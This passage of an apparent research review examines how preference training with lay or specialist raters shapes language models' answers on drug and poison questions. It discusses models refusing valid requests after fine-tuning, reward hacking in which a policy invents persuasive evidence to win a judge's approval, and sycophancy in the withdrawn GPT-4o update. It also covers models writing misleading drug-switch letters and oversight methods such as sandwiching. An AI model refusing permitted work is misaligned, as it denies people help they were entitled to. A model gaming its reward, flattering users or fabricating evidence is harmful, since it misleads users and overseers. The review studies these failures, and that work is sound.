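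Accuracy stayed flat, but it had almost no room to rise, whatever the reward. A policy that can work out 12–14% of the answers and has to guess the rest will be right at most 56–57% of the time, unless the wording of the choices gives something away. The policy could still improve its arguments, which the reward model could not check against the story.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used Chatbot Arena rankings, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Llama 2 could not process that much text, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy reason before it answered, whereas the original policy had answered first, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original run it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. A training curve in the article's appendix runs from 36% to 70%. The new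 instructions also describe a check that marks each quotation as genuine or not, which would make invented evidence much less rewarding.

To separate these changes, another experiment kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's story and again withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text seems to account for most of the gain. But there was no longer any reward hacking, which the article defines as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Since the text was still missing, the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop it, though no other run tested which. The article's summary therefore goes too far in attributing the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

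The ablation also does not show whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers more convincing. A policy can gain reward by arguing better while its accuracy stays the same, which was the original complaint. Chandna and colleagues did not run the human study needed to show whether this happened.

They found smaller problems in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not run a corrected version. The programming result is therefore less in doubt than the reading results. It is also arguably closer to the case of a rater who checks only what she knows how to check.

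#### The dispute over realism

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited, since they retrained a model in just one of the three setups and on a tight computing budget. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that an ordinary RLHF pipeline would probably produce much smaller effects than those originally reported.

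The version posted on LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original researchers. They regard the flawed rewards as part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long article either. They neither prompted the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception. They also point out that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power for very long ones.

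The reply is a reasonable defence of an experiment with deliberately weak supervision, but it fits less well with the original paper, which describes its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. Earlier studies had also used judges who couldn't read the passage, but gave them help, such as a tool to verify quotations. A developer would also be unlikely to train a model mostly on questions the developer had no way to answer.

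### Missing text and missing expertise

Both teams gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, or to neither. The overdose question is different, because a language model's pre-training text probably describes the delayed course of paracetamol poisoning many times, while the lay rater knows nothing about it. The nearest equivalent would be to give the whole story to the policy and none of it to the reward model, but neither team reports such a run.

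The outcome of that run is hard to predict. If true answers are easier to argue for, because real evidence fits together better than invented evidence, even an uninformed judge would reward them more often, and accuracy would rise. Debate between models relies on a similar advantage. If fluent inventions are just as persuasive, the reward would not favor accurate answers, even when the policy could produce them.

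Missing text is also an imperfect substitute for missing expertise because lay raters often have prior beliefs about the subject. A judge who hasn't read a story has no opinion about its plot, so the judge's errors go in both directions before the policy learns to persuade. But a lay rater who thinks that poisons act quickly will favour answer B from the first comparison. This error is systematic, which in theory makes it more harmful, so the reading experiment may understate the problem in this respect.

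In other respects, the experiment probably overstates the problem. Lay people know something about medicine, and most participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey did not accept the wrong advice. A reward model trained on lay rankings also starts with whatever pharmacology it learned in pre-training, whereas checking an argument about a story requires information about that particular story.

The remedies also differ. Chandna and colleagues could supply the missing text with a longer input. A developer can give a rater a treatment guideline, but the rater still has to suspect that answer B needs checking, find the relevant passage and apply it to this patient. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' ability, which they name as a limitation, so their results can't show how much a specialist would have caught in the same three minutes.

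### Truthfulness after training on everyday preferences

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the factual accuracy of models trained on ordinary preference data. They used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness rankings to train four open models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the answers that raters had chosen, then applied either reinforcement learning with a reward model or DPO. The reward model correctly predicted raters' choices on 69% of unseen pairs.

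The test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models that repeat common human falsehoods. The models chose from four or five answers. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and methods. This is almost certainly a relative fall rather than a fall in percentage points, though the paper does not specify. The same list of results includes a 31% improvement in recognizing immoral actions, where the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%, which is 31% only in relative terms. A model that started with 40% correct on TruthfulQA would therefore end with 30%.

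The fall may not support the worry about lay raters, even though answer B is the kind of falsehood that TruthfulQA tests for. Most of the fall came from the first step, in which the model imitates chosen answers and does not train on any comparison. Raters' tastes affect that step because the raters picked the answers, but fine-tuning on any chat transcripts of similar quality might have done the same damage. The paper describes no run on randomly picked answers, which would settle the question. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages likewise found that most of the models' sycophancy was there before preference training began.

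Li and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about groups of people. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, again mostly in the first step. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness data made the models more likely to agree with users in general. If so, the models could also agree with a user who says he feels fine after an overdose. All four models are small and several years old, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure what a model would write to a worried patient.

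### Whether a model can outdo its raters

Raters' ignorance need not limit what training can achieve if a model can learn from their rankings to favor correct answers and then apply its own knowledge where the raters were wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of the raters.

The method has three steps. The researchers fine-tune a small model on gold labels and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels, to find out how well it could have done. The main measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

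performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − small model's accuracy)

Suppose that lay rankings of answers to medication questions are right 61% of the time, as the *MEDHALU* study implies, and that a reward model trained on correct rankings would be right 90% of the time, an invented figure. A student model trained on the lay rankings would then reach about 64% if it recovered 10% of the gap, about 75% if it recovered half, and about 84% if it recovered 80%.

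Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% in the best cases and almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. The third task was to predict the human preferences in the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models. Students recovered only about 10% on this task, and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

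The third task is the closest to preference training, and its result is discouraging. One reason not to apply it directly to drug questions is that its gold labels were people's choices, which partly reflect taste. A large model may have learned that paracetamol can destroy the liver after a symptom-free day, but it can't infer from general knowledge whether a particular group of raters likes bullet points. The language datasets have more definite answers, so they may be a better guide to how a model handles factual questions, although they were fairly easy for a large model. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the reward models.

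#### When students copy the mistakes

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. In the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy on the gold labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would typically have raised the recovered share by about five percentage points, but a developer needs gold labels to identify the peak.

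Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. In an initial experiment with different types of error, students also did better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. Lay raters' guesses follow no pattern that a student could learn, but "no symptoms means no harm" is a short rule that fits many comparisons, so a student could pick it up more easily. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simple training on the flawed labels should lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly and so perform no better than the supervisor.

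Results on the language datasets were much better with an extra loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not work everywhere. If the student's own predictions tended towards a medical misconception, the extra term would presumably reinforce it.

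The researchers list two reasons their experiment may be too optimistic about future systems that surpass human ability. First, language models have trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so human errors may be easier for them to imitate than the errors of a small model. This concern also applies to drug questions. Second, the pre-training text already contains human-level answers to the test questions. That is an unfair advantage in a test meant to represent superhuman systems, but it is normal for a question about paracetamol, since toxicologists have written down the correct answer many times.

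#### Later theory and a small medical model

Later work explains when to expect a student to improve on its labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a result for regression, in which a model predicts a number.

The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount that the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. If the labels have an average error of 0.10 and the student's predictions differ from them by 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. A developer could in principle estimate the improvement from this disagreement without gold labels, but the guarantee holds only under the theorem's assumptions.

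Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive limits for classification, which is closer to choosing between two answers. The student's accuracy depends on the supervisor's accuracy, and its calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right) depends on the supervisor's calibration. Lay raters who are confidently wrong about a poison would be both inaccurate and poorly calibrated supervisors. Yao, Yang and colleagues also warn that too much optimization can make the student rely too heavily on the weak labels.

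All of this assumes that the student model already has the relevant knowledge. *MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a medical model with only about 0.1 billion parameters. Training greatly widened the gap between the probabilities the model gave to correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy changed little. The paper concludes that, at this size, preference training sharpens distinctions the model can already make and does not create new knowledge. Expert rankings might therefore not help a model that small much more than rankings from non-experts.

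### Lay and specialist rankings of the same answers

The most direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers to medical or drug questions, one copy with rankings from laypeople and the other with rankings from specialists. A brief search of arXiv found no such experiment, though a medical journal could have published one.

Several medical models were trained on preferences from only one kind of source. *MedGo* (2024), a Chinese medical model, was trained using DPO with data based on doctors' feedback. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes two rounds of DPO on the choices of three licensed internal medicine physicians, who picked the best and worst of three versions of a clinical note. Neither account of the preference data mentions lay raters, so any improvement could come from the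 physicians' expertise or from more training on the task.

*Hippocrates* (2024) replaced the human raters with GPT-4, which labelled the medical preference data for $120. Two doctors checked 250 of the examples and agreed with each other on 70.8% of them (kappa 0.42). The paper treats GPT-4's agreement with the doctors as within the range of human experts. That standard is fairly easy to meet when the doctors disagree this often, and meeting it doesn't show that either the doctors or GPT-4 chose the correct answers.

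A good comparison would use the same questions, answer pairs and number of rankings for both copies, and have specialists who took no part in the ranking test the results. It would also need a third copy, trained on specialist rankings with enough of them reversed at random to match the lay raters' accuracy. For medication questions, where the implied accuracies are 73% for specialists and 61% for lay people, about a quarter of the rankings would need to be reversed. If the copy trained on lay rankings did worse than the third copy, the direction of the lay raters' errors would be doing harm, in addition to the number of errors.

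## Tests and case reports of released models on drug and poison questions

A released model's wrong answer about a drug could come from any stage of its training, including steps the developer doesn't describe. Tests of released models are still useful because people ask these models about overdoses, and because some mistakes hint at their cause. For example, if a model can state a fact correctly but writes the opposite when a user asks it to, the mistake isn't due to missing knowledge.

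### Two names for one drug

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, looked for mistakes of this kind. Many medicines have both a generic name and a brand name, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. The researchers picked 50 drugs with one name of each kind, some common in the text that language models train on and others rare. In earlier work, they had found that all five models in the test could match such names almost perfectly.

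They then asked each model for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead. They also tried the reverse switch, with similar results. A model that can match the two names to the same drug should detect that switching achieves nothing. In some runs, the prompt added a hint that the model could refuse, an instruction to recall how the two names were related before answering, or both.

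| Model | Refusals out of 50, no hint | With permission to refuse | With both hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | – | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | little change | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | little change | at least 33 |

With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave the right reason in all 47 refusals. Llama 3 8B mostly refused without explaining what was wrong with the request, so it may have learned from the hints only that refusing was acceptable.

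Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smallest models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, on 300 of these requests, each paired with an answer that one of the three GPT models had written with both hints in its prompt. They then tested both fine-tuned models on 100 requests about cancer drugs not used in training, this time without permission to refuse. GPT-4o-mini refused all 100, up from 12, and gave the correct reason for 79. Llama refused 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason for 70. Refusals also rose for similar requests about performers, places, and writers with pen names. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed. Fine-tuning Llama took less than an hour and cost an estimated $10 or less.

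#### Knowledge or behaviour

These results point to trained behaviour rather than missing knowledge. Telling GPT-4 that it could refuse gave it no pharmacological information, but raised its refusals from 0 to 32. 300 letters about medicines can't have taught a model which writers used which pen names. The models must already have had the relevant facts and not used them.

Compliance was sometimes less foolish than it looks. A brand-name product can have different inactive ingredients from the generic, or come from a faulty batch, and a model can't rule out side effects discovered after its training ended. Some of the models may also have treated the letter as a copywriting job in which the client is responsible for the facts. Still, a reader who takes such a letter seriously may wrongly believe that the generic is safer. A better answer would have pointed out that the generic contains the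 same drug and asked what the side effects were.

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models that reason before they answer may do better, but did not test any.

The experiment also does not show that preference rankings caused the behaviour. They could have, because a rater who doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen would see a refusal as a failure to do the job and prefer a well-written letter. But a model also learns to do what the prompt asks when it imitates written answers, before any ranking takes place. Chen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to instruction tuning and RLHF together and did not compare models from before and after either step. For an open model, researchers could run the same 50 requests on saved versions from each stage of training,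 as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. That would show whether preference training raised compliance, but not whether raters with pharmacological training would have prevented the increase.

### Needless refusals

The fine-tuned models also refused some valid requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 such requests: ten about real drug safety recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), five about imaginary cancelled events, and five about real government announcements. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of the 20 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Both refused more often than they had before fine-tuning.

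The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not cause over-rejection, partly because the models always explained their refusals. That conclusion seems generous, given that GPT-4o-mini refused 25% of requests and Llama refused 40%. With only 20 requests, the true rates could plausibly be from about 9% to 49% for GPT-4o-mini and from 19% to 64% for Llama.

This is probably because all 300 training requests were illogical, so nothing in training required the models to distinguish them from valid ones. The rule "refuse letters that urge people to switch drugs" would have fitted the examples about as well as "refuse when the two drugs are the same", and a genuine recall notice largely matches the first rule. The models wrote that the requests might be unrealistic, which is how a recent recall would appear to a model whose training data did not mention it.

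Refusing to answer differs from referring someone to a doctor. In the overdose example, "go to hospital now" is the right answer, and a bare refusal to discuss overdoses would leave out the one thing the user needs to know. Many other drug questions don't need even a referral. Suppose an adult asks whether she can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together for a headache. This is safe for most adults, and a pharmacist would say so, perhaps after asking about stomach ulcers or kidney disease. The reply "I can't give medical advice, please ask your doctor" contains no false statement, but it leaves her in pain or sends her to an appointment she probably doesn't need.

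#### Whether raters could teach it

Raters who can't judge the risk could plausibly teach a model to refuse or to refer people to a doctor needlessly. If a rater doesn't know whether a drug combination is dangerous, choosing the cautious answer protects her from blame. Checking facts won't help her much either, because it can expose a wrong dose but not needless advice to "ask your doctor."

The arithmetic is the same as for the overdose question, again with invented numbers. Suppose 40% of raters know that the combination is usually safe, and choose the direct answer 90% of the time. The other 60% don't know, and choose the cautious answer 80% of the time. The direct answer then wins

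0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

of the comparisons. With β = 0.2, a model that starts by answering directly 70% of the time ends at 61%. If the uninformed raters always choose caution, it ends at 12%.

But raters could just as well lean the other way. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked answers down much more for refusing than for factual errors, though those tasks carried little risk, and raters may become more cautious when a question mentions pills or poison. The developer's instructions probably matter too. A rater who is unsure will follow them instead of judging the risk, favouring caution if they put harmlessness first and the direct answer if they put helpfulness first.

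Specialist raters might also favor too much caution. A pharmacist knows that the two painkillers are usually safe together, but may work in a profession where a needless referral rarely gets anyone into trouble. Researchers could test this by giving pharmacists and lay raters pairs of direct and cautious answers to questions that a standard reference clearly settles, then comparing how often each group chooses the cautious answer. Caution would have to be right for some of the questions, because otherwise a group that always preferred the direct answer would look well informed.

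### Specialists' verdicts on toxicology answers

In most toxicology evaluations, specialists score the answers of released models. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's prospects, cites studies in which people often could not tell ChatGPT's answers about poisoning from those of clinical toxicologists. Readers also rated ChatGPT's answers highly for relevance and readability. These results are mildly encouraging, but whether an answer passes for an expert's depends partly on its style, and lay readers also could not tell GPT-3's less accurate medical answers from doctors' answers.

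*Clinical Management of Wasp Stings Using Large Language Models* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately and completely four chatbots answered questions about wasp stings. Wasp venom can cause severe allergic reactions and, after many stings, organ failure. Eight specialists wrote 50 questions on subjects such as first aid, drug treatment and complications, and the lead researcher put them to the chatbots on one day in August 2024. The specialists then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

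In the article's summary, the average scores are 4.7 for Claude Pro and 4.5 for ChatGPT 4.0 (the version running GPT-4). The second figure can't be right if it covers the same answers, because only 13.9% of ChatGPT's ratings were 5s. Even if all the others had been 4s, its average would be about 4.1. The detailed accuracy scores average roughly 4.6 for Claude Pro, 4.0 for ChatGPT, 3.8 for Baidu's ERNIE Bot 3.5 and 3.5 for ERNIE Bot 4.0. On 20 clinical cases, Claude Pro averaged 4.8 for accuracy, compared with 3.5 for ERNIE Bot 3.5.

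The best of these chatbots did well on a fairly obscure kind of poisoning more than two years ago. It is harder to tell how dangerous its remaining mistakes were, because a score of 4 could mean a missing detail or a wrong dose in an otherwise good answer. The scoring was also somewhat circular, because the specialists who wrote the questions scored the answers, and four of them had helped write the Chinese consensus on treating wasp stings. There is no single international guideline, so a high score may partly mean that the chatbot agreed with that consensus.

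#### Facts the model did not have

A study of liver injury caused by medicines shows the effect of missing knowledge more clearly. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 questions about liver injury that occurs unpredictably at ordinary doses, unlike that from a paracetamol overdose. They tested three versions of GPT-4o. One answered from memory. Another was told to rely only on LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's reference work on the subject, but had no access to its text. The third received the five most relevant passages from LiverTox with each question. Three liver specialists scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them.

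| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Completeness | Overall, including conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 3.64 | 3.50 | 3.67 |
| Instruction to use LiverTox, no text | 3.24 | 3.36 | 3.47 |
| LiverTox passages supplied | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.47 |

The instruction did not improve scores and may have lowered them slightly, though the difference was not significant. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o, where a sentence or two in the prompt was enough to bring out facts the model already had. In this test, GPT-4o needed the passages to do better. Even Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored about as well with the passages (3.76) as GPT-4o did without them.

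LiverTox grades each drug from A to E by how likely it is to injure the liver. Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, has an A, the grade for a well-known cause of liver injury. GPT-4o gave it a D from memory and a C with the instruction, and attributed the C to "the LiverTox database". It also wrote that liver injury from the antifungal drug ketoconazole depends on the dose, which it does not, and that long-term use of the heart drug amiodarone can cause liver cancer, a link the specialists did not find in LiverTox. Some of these mistakes understate a danger and others overstate it, so the published examples, at least, show no bias towards reassurance.

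Preference rankings could not have supplied GPT-4o with a grade it had never learned. Raters may have taught it to state a grade anyway by ranking admissions of ignorance lower, but we don't know whether this happened.

Rao and colleagues found no hallucinations in the 100 answers from the four systems that received LiverTox passages. This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they counted any statement not in LiverTox as a hallucination. A true statement from another source would have counted against the versions that answered from memory, while the others had only LiverTox to draw on. All the models in the study are also a few generations old.

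#### Higher scores with more errors

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on the notes of 256 real patients admitted to a Chinese hospital for acute poisoning, mostly by drugs or pesticides. The models wrote the record that a senior doctor normally writes after first seeing a patient. Three senior emergency physicians scored these and the original records, without knowing who or what had written them, and counted the errors.

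| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score (out of 25) | 23.30 | 24.14 | 23.86 |
| Current diagnosis (out of 5) | 4.43 | 4.69 | 4.86 |
| Prognosis (out of 5) | 4.65 | 4.73 | 4.39 |
| Errors per record | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Omissions per record | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inventions per record | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Records with a high potential for harm | 5 | 8 | 2 |

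DeepSeek's records had the highest total score but also the most errors, nearly twice as many as the physicians' records. The people who scored the records also counted the errors, so they had noticed them. The scoring form gave equal weight to five parts of the record. DeepSeek gained on the list of alternative diagnoses and the prognosis, which a busy doctor may keep short, while the physicians did better on the diagnosis itself. If a developer trained a model on rankings made from the total scores, the reward would be somewhat wrong even though all the raters were specialists. On average, the model would get more credit for a full discussion of the prognosis than it would lose for leaving out an abnormal vital sign.

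Omissions account for most of the gap in errors. The models invented things about as rarely as the physicians, who occasionally recorded drugs that the patient never received. This is consistent with the task, since the models had the earlier notes and mainly had to summarize them. The test is weaker evidence of whether they could have worked out the poison or the treatment on their own, and it did not measure how they would answer a frightened user who had no notes.

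The published significance tests for harm don't match the published means and counts. Zhu and colleagues report that average potential harm did not differ significantly between the groups (F = 0.97), but their means and standard deviations imply an F of about 12.6, which would be highly significant. They also report a significant difference in the number of records with a high potential for harm (p = 0.02), but counts of 8, 5 and 2 out of 256 give a p-value of about 0.16 in an ordinary chi-square test. If the means and counts are correct, the models' records were probably somewhat more harmful on average, and the difference in the number of records with a high potential for harm could be due to chance.

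#### Questions without one right answer

Some toxicological questions have no single gold label. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, had ChatGPT work out how much acetyl tributyl citrate, a substance used to soften plastics, a person could swallow every day for life without expecting harm. Toxicologists call this the permitted daily exposure. They usually start from the highest dose that caused no harm in an animal study, multiply it by a person's body weight, and divide by factors that allow for uncertainty, such as the difference between rats and people:

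permitted daily exposure = (harmless dose per kg × body weight) / combined uncertainty factor

With a short prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave answers of 5, 20, 100 and 300 mg a day in different runs. With a detailed, step-by-step prompt, the answers ranged from about 20 to 300 mg. When the researchers told the model to use only the documents they supplied, the answers still included 14, 25 and 100 mg. Some answers cited sources that did not exist or that the researchers could not verify.

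Toxicologists also disagree about the harmless dose in animals. The European Food Safety Authority set it at 100 mg per kilogram, while other assessments chose 300 because they did not regard the mild effects between those doses as harmful. If ChatGPT always started from one of these two figures, that choice explains at most a threefold difference between its answers. Its uncertainty factors must then differ by at least twenty times to account for the rest of the sixtyfold range. For a 50 kg person and a starting dose of 100 mg/kg, a combined factor of 1,000 gives 5 mg a day, and a factor of 50 gives 100 mg.

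Bassan and colleagues stress that the exercise was not a benchmark, and they don't report how often each answer came up. But it raises a problem for preference training, because a specialist who sees answers of 20 and 100 mg may find both defensible. To rank them, she has to judge whether the model chose suitable studies and justified its factors, which takes much longer than comparing two numbers. A lay rater can't make these judgments. Both raters might also prefer an answer that gives one firm number to one that explains why the number is uncertain, although the second would be more honest, since the calculation gave a different result when repeated.

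### The bromism case

Evaluations like these measure only models' answers, so evidence of what happens to people who act on those answers comes mainly from case reports. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the doctors held him involuntarily. *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published the report on 5 August 2025, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

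The man had bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromide salts were common ingredients of sedatives in the early twentieth century, when doctors thought bromism contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. The patient's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the normal upper limit. Once he had improved, he said he had decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He had studied nutrition at college and saw this as an experiment. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online, after reading in a conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can take the place of chloride. He recovered during three weeks in hospital.

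The doctors never saw that conversation, so they cannot know exactly what ChatGPT told him. They inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they think the answer he read was probably about some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, it included bromide in its reply. It mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

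Later accounts overstate this evidence. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested he swap sodium chloride for sodium bromide. It may have, but the published report supports only the claim that he read about the substitution in the chatbot's answers.

The doctors' own test is the more useful evidence about the model, even though it was a single informal query. The answer they got isn't exactly false, because bromide does replace chloride in some chemical uses, and a chemist ranking answers to that question might put it first. But it is dangerous if the reader is thinking about food. A toxicologist would be more likely to think of that and to prefer an answer that asked about the purpose or warned against eating bromide. A lay rater who had never heard of bromism would have no reason to notice that the warning was missing. The case is therefore consistent with a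 gap in the raters' knowledge, but it is just as consistent with a model that had learned about bromide mainly from chemistry texts, or with a developer who never included such questions in the training data.

A single case also can't show how often something happens. Yong and colleagues mention a case in which a chatbot helped. A patient in Turkey became agitated and started hallucinating two hours after drinking a herbal tea, and no botanist was available. Google's Gemini identified a seed as *Datura stramonium*, a poisonous plant, and the doctors treated the patient accordingly. A botanist later confirmed the identification. We can't tell from either report whether chatbots help or harm more people who have swallowed something poisonous, because that would require counting the conversations that led to no case report.

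### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described how people's ratings entered the training in one well-known failure of a released model. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it had become flattering and far too agreeable. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the model not only flattered people but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

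OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the main signal scores the correct overdose answer, A, one point above a reassuring but wrong answer, B, while users' ratings favour B by two points. If the developer adds the user signal with weight w, A's lead in the combined score is 1 − 2w. At a weight of 0.25, A still leads by half a point, and with β = 0.2 a model that starts at 70% correct ends at 97%. At a weight of 0.6, B leads by 0.2 points and the same model ends at 46%.

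The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If users' ratings favour agreement, a model trained on them will do well in a test that uses them.

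The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th to reduce the effect and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

This is better evidence about cause than the bromism report, because OpenAI knew what had gone into the training. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the user signal. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI thinks can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither statement gives results for medical questions.

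#### How user ratings differ from rankings

In a preference ranking, a hired rater compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty affects them all equally. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is normally rating one answer on its own, and a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was poor or that the news was bad. Someone told to go to hospital tonight may not click thumbs-up, however accurate the advice. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to score reassuring answers higher.

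Users also have a personal stake, because they wrote the question and an answer that agrees with them supports their view of themselves or their situation. Hired raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to enjoy agreement, though the audits of preference data found that they can still prefer it. Developers can also pay raters to check facts or instruct them to skip a question. Users choose when to rate an answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

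In some fields, users have an advantage over hired raters because they find out whether the answer worked. A programmer whose code crashes knows that something is wrong even without understanding why. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A pharmacist who asks about a drug interaction may also judge the answer much better than a contractor who has never dispensed a medicine, but the developer can't tell from the click that it came from a pharmacist.

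This advantage mostly disappears with paracetamol. A user who reads answer B twelve hours after an overdose feels well, is probably relieved, and can click thumbs-up straight away. Liver failure may not follow until the second or third day. By then he is unlikely to change his rating, so the thumbs-up will stay in the developer's data.

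## Trials of helping non-specialists judge answers

A developer who gets rankings from hired raters rather than users can help the raters judge the answers first. A rater could read a list of an answer's flaws, follow an argument between two models, or look the question up. Researchers study such help as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

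### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experimental design for this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model, by training it or by any other means, without help from the specialists. When the ordinary people think they have succeeded, the specialists check the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-specialists keep trying until they are satisfied, and in the outer loop, the researchers use the specialists' verdict to decide whether to change the method. The aim is a method that works at the first attempt, so that people could eventually use it on questions no specialist can check.

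Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 had trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts, so it probably contained many correct answers that it did not reliably give. Medicine suits such a trial because many people know less about it than the model's training data covers, and doctors can check the outcome.

The strict form of the design bars raters from consulting specialists or anything specialists have written, such as a treatment guideline. This restriction makes sense as practice for questions that nobody can answer yet, but a developer who only wants better rankings of answers about overdoses has no reason to accept it.

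### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the specialists. One task used four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used the QuALITY stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read a whole story.

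| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better on average than either did alone, but each average covers four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant in each group who scored 84% or 89% without help, because the design requires people who lack that knowledge. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, whereas a rater of new answers gets no such feedback.

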